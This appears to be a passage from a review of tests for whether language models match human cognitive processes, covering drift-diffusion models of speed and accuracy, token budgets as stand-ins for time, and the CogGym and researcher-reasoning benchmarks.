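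Testing a model on new tasks helps rule out the possibility that it has only learned the results of familiar experiments. Changing the instructions tests whether it responds to the task. For example, if people are told to pick the slot machine that pays less, their choices reverse. A model that still predicts the usual choices has learned only what people usually do. Researchers should also give the changed instructions to people instead of guessing how they would react.

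A test of any claim about behaviour over several steps must also let the model run freely, because Centaur could predict single choices well and still fail to adapt when it generated its own sequence of choices.

Averages can hide large differences. If everyone pauses for one second, the average pause is the same as if half the people pause for 0.5 seconds and half for 1.5. The model should therefore match the whole distribution of people's answers and response times. It should also make the same errors as people on the same items.

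The most demanding requirement is that an intervention should change the model's behaviour in the same way it changes people's. Researchers might, for example, shorten the time available or add something to remember. Two systems that agree for different reasons will often stop agreeing when conditions change. Passing such a test still isn't logical proof, since Block's programmers could have prepared for that intervention too. But if a model passes several such tests that its training didn't cover, its match with people is much less likely to be a coincidence.

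### Speed against accuracy

People can decide faster if they accept more mistakes, so time pressure is a suitable intervention. The usual account for choices between two options is the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough for one answer:

dx = v dt + σ dW.

Here x is the balance of evidence, v is the drift (how quickly evidence for the correct answer builds up), and σ is the size of the random noise dW. The balance starts at 0. The person answers correctly if it reaches a and wrongly if it reaches −a. With v and σ both set to 1, the general formulas in Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, simplify to

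accuracy = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵃ)

mean decision time = a × tanh(a).

| Boundary a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 s |

A person in a hurry lowers the boundary. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts decision time by 70% and accuracy by 15 percentage points, to 73%. A harder question reduces the drift. If the drift falls to 0.5 while the boundary stays at 1, accuracy is also 73%, but the decision takes 0.92 seconds. The same accuracy can therefore come with a very fast decision when the person is hurried or a slow one when the question is hard, and a model should show both patterns.

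Combining the two formulas removes the boundary, which nobody can observe directly. If p is the accuracy, then

time = ½ (2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose people follow this curve, and that a reasoning model gets 88% of the same questions right with an average of 760 tokens. One second then corresponds to 1,000 tokens. With that conversion fixed, the model should get about 73% right with 230 tokens and 62% with 60.

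*SATBench* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this kind on image recognition. In it, 148 people named the object in a picture when a beep sounded, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the picture appeared. The researchers used a beep to set the response time because people who choose their own time spend longer on harder pictures, which mixes up the effects of time and difficulty. They compared people with vision networks that can answer after different amounts of computation, checking how closely the accuracy curves matched, how steep they were, and whether the same categories were hard for both.

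For a reasoning model, the equivalent of the beep would be Wang's proposed token budget, where researchers ask for an answer when the budget runs out. For very quick decisions, they could stop the model at an earlier layer instead.

Most existing studies of token limits test something slightly different. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) capped the output of Phi-4-reasoning, which normally wrote about 6,000 tokens, at 1,024. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 53%, and the paper describes reasoning models' performance as collapsing below roughly 512 tokens. That looks more like a sudden failure than a gradual trade-off, but unfinished answers may explain part of the drop, because a model that reaches the cap before stating an answer gets no credit, while a person who hears the beep can still guess.

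Models are also poor at hurrying when asked. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that urgent wording shortened their responses by only about 5% to 11% on average, depending on the question set. In *Engagement Process* (2026), a model that had been rewarded only for correct answers during training was told to stay within 1,000 tokens. It answered 79% of problems correctly, but only 28% both correctly and within the limit.

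Turning reasoning off is a cruder way to save time, and its effects vary by model. In *StreamDecisionBench* (2026), it made the model Luna about 1.1 seconds faster but lowered its accuracy by 46 points. Another model, Terra, became about 0.8 seconds faster and still got 82% right.

To show that a model matches the timing of human thought, a test would need to measure elapsed time as well as count tokens. *Late but Valuable* (2026) set a deadline of 2.1 seconds. The answers with more than 150 thinking tokens brought the largest gains, but none of them met the deadline.

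### Results that would count against a match

If a model's accuracy stayed the same as its token budget shrank, tokens would not affect the model the way time affects people. Vankov and colleagues found roughly this on five of six tasks. A sudden fall to chance would also count against a match, because people lose accuracy gradually. A smooth decline in average accuracy would not be enough to show a match, because the average can fall smoothly even if each problem has its own sudden threshold. Researchers would need to look at each problem separately. The match would also fail if the conversion from tokens to seconds had to change with every budget.

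The timing of errors is a finer test. It requires a version of the experiment in which people and models choose when to answer, with a penalty for slowness. In the simple drift-diffusion model above, errors take exactly as long as correct answers, but people's errors can be faster or slower. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, had 20 people each judge the tilt of a striped patch 5,000 times under five levels of time pressure. Errors were on average 38 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the second-fastest condition and 51 milliseconds slower with no time pressure.

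Even an extended drift-diffusion model couldn't reproduce this reversal when time pressure changed only its decision boundary. A language model should therefore have to match people's behavior rather than the drift-diffusion model's predictions. On this task, its traces should be shorter for wrong answers than for right ones under moderate time pressure, and longer under none. The pattern may differ on other tasks. On ARC puzzles, people's failed attempts were shorter than their successful ones even without time pressure.

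A test should also check where a model spends its time. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes the best policy for someone who wants as many rewards as possible in a fixed period, which is to decide quickly when the evidence is either very clear or absent and take longest in between. People don't always follow this policy, but a model that wrote its longest traces on questions it had no way of answering would be far from it.

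If a model failed any of these tests, that would be evidence against a process match on that task, assuming tokens stand in for time. The model could still match human output, or match the human process under another linking hypothesis.

### CogGym

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 language models with people on 258 experiments, mostly about everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for a bad outcome. The same specification generates both the web page for human participants and the prompt for the model, which addresses the first of Shah and colleagues' stages well. *COGGYM* measures fit with R², the squared correlation between the average human and model responses.

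| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Wu and colleagues also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a stricter ceiling because it includes differences between groups of participants, and it leaves a smaller gap between the model and people.

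In CogGym, larger models with public weights fitted people better on text experiments, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and on those, Gemini 3.1 Pro fitted people better where its accuracy was higher relative to people's. So CogGym shows no sign of the inverse scaling that appears with reading times, at least for models released up to April 2026. This supports the claim about scale, but only for output match.

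A model can get a perfect R² without matching people's ratings. If people rate three characters' blame at 20, 50 and 80, a model that rates them 48, 50 and 52 gets a perfect score, and so does one that rates them 80, 50 and 20. CogGym therefore also compares whole distributions of responses, which would expose both faults. However, the models gave nearly the same answer every time, so CogGym asked them to state how responses would be distributed. This tests whether a model can describe how people's responses vary, but not whether its own responses vary in the same way.

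The contamination check is useful but limited. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, and recognising a paper was not significantly related to fit. But a model could have learned a result without being able to recall the paper's title.

CogGym is one of the broadest tests of output match so far, but it leaves out response times and any task in which the participant's earlier responses affect what happens next. It therefore can't test the speed–accuracy trade-off or free-running behaviour.

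### Predicting a researcher's next idea

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tried to test individual thinking over a longer period. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and extracted the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. They gave a model an author's papers on earlier topics and had it produce the reasoning for a paper on the author's latest topic. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored from 1 to 5 how similar the model's reasoning was to the author's real reasoning.

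| Papers the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Another author's | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| The author's own | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |

Models scored higher when given the author's own papers than when given another author's, and Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that models can imitate individual behaviour. But every model scored slightly higher still with no papers. Perhaps the wrong author's papers misled the models more than the right author's did. Simple baselines matter because, without the no-papers condition, this result would have looked like a clear success. The author's own papers did slightly improve some models' separate scores for consistency with the author's way of thinking, such as preferred strategies.

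Human raters were harsher, judging that GPT-5.1 had carried over the author's pattern of thinking in 2% of cases and Qwen3-235B in none. Gu and colleagues conclude that current models imitate what researchers do without internalising how they think.

Testing a model on a later, unfamiliar topic is a good way to prevent copying, although the later paper may be in the model's training data. The benchmark also lacks a human comparison. A colleague who had read the same papers might not predict the author's next idea either, in which case the models' failure would be little evidence of how they differ from people.

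The larger problem is that the data come from papers, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge are "not raw cognitive streams" and are shaped by discussion, revision and the conventions of a field. An introduction is usually written after the work is finished, and it gives the reasons in the order that best persuades a reader. It leaves out the abandoned ideas and the months when nothing worked. A model that reproduced it perfectly would match the author's finished argument, but not how the author arrived at it. Dated notebooks, successive drafts or keystroke logs would be a better record of the author's thinking, though still incomplete.

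### When prediction is enough

Many people who use these models don't need a process match. Wu and colleagues mention testing an experiment's design before running it on people, and simulating customers' reactions to a product. A company choosing between two labels only needs the model to predict which one customers will prefer, even if the model doesn't hesitate as they do. These uses need an output match with the right group of people, which the company can check against a sample of real answers. Good prediction can also help researchers find patterns that their theories miss, as Centaur did with the choices between products.

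Predictive accuracy is a less reliable guide when conditions change. Suppose an engineer wants to know how many more mistakes pilots will make if a new alarm gives them half a second less to respond. A model trained only on unhurried decisions could predict those very well and still be wrong about the alarm. With enough data from hurried pilots, a simple fitted curve might be enough, without any theory of how pilots think. Without such data, the engineer has to rely on the model responding to time pressure as people do. Simulating a long negotiation requires something similar, because each reply depends on the ones before it.
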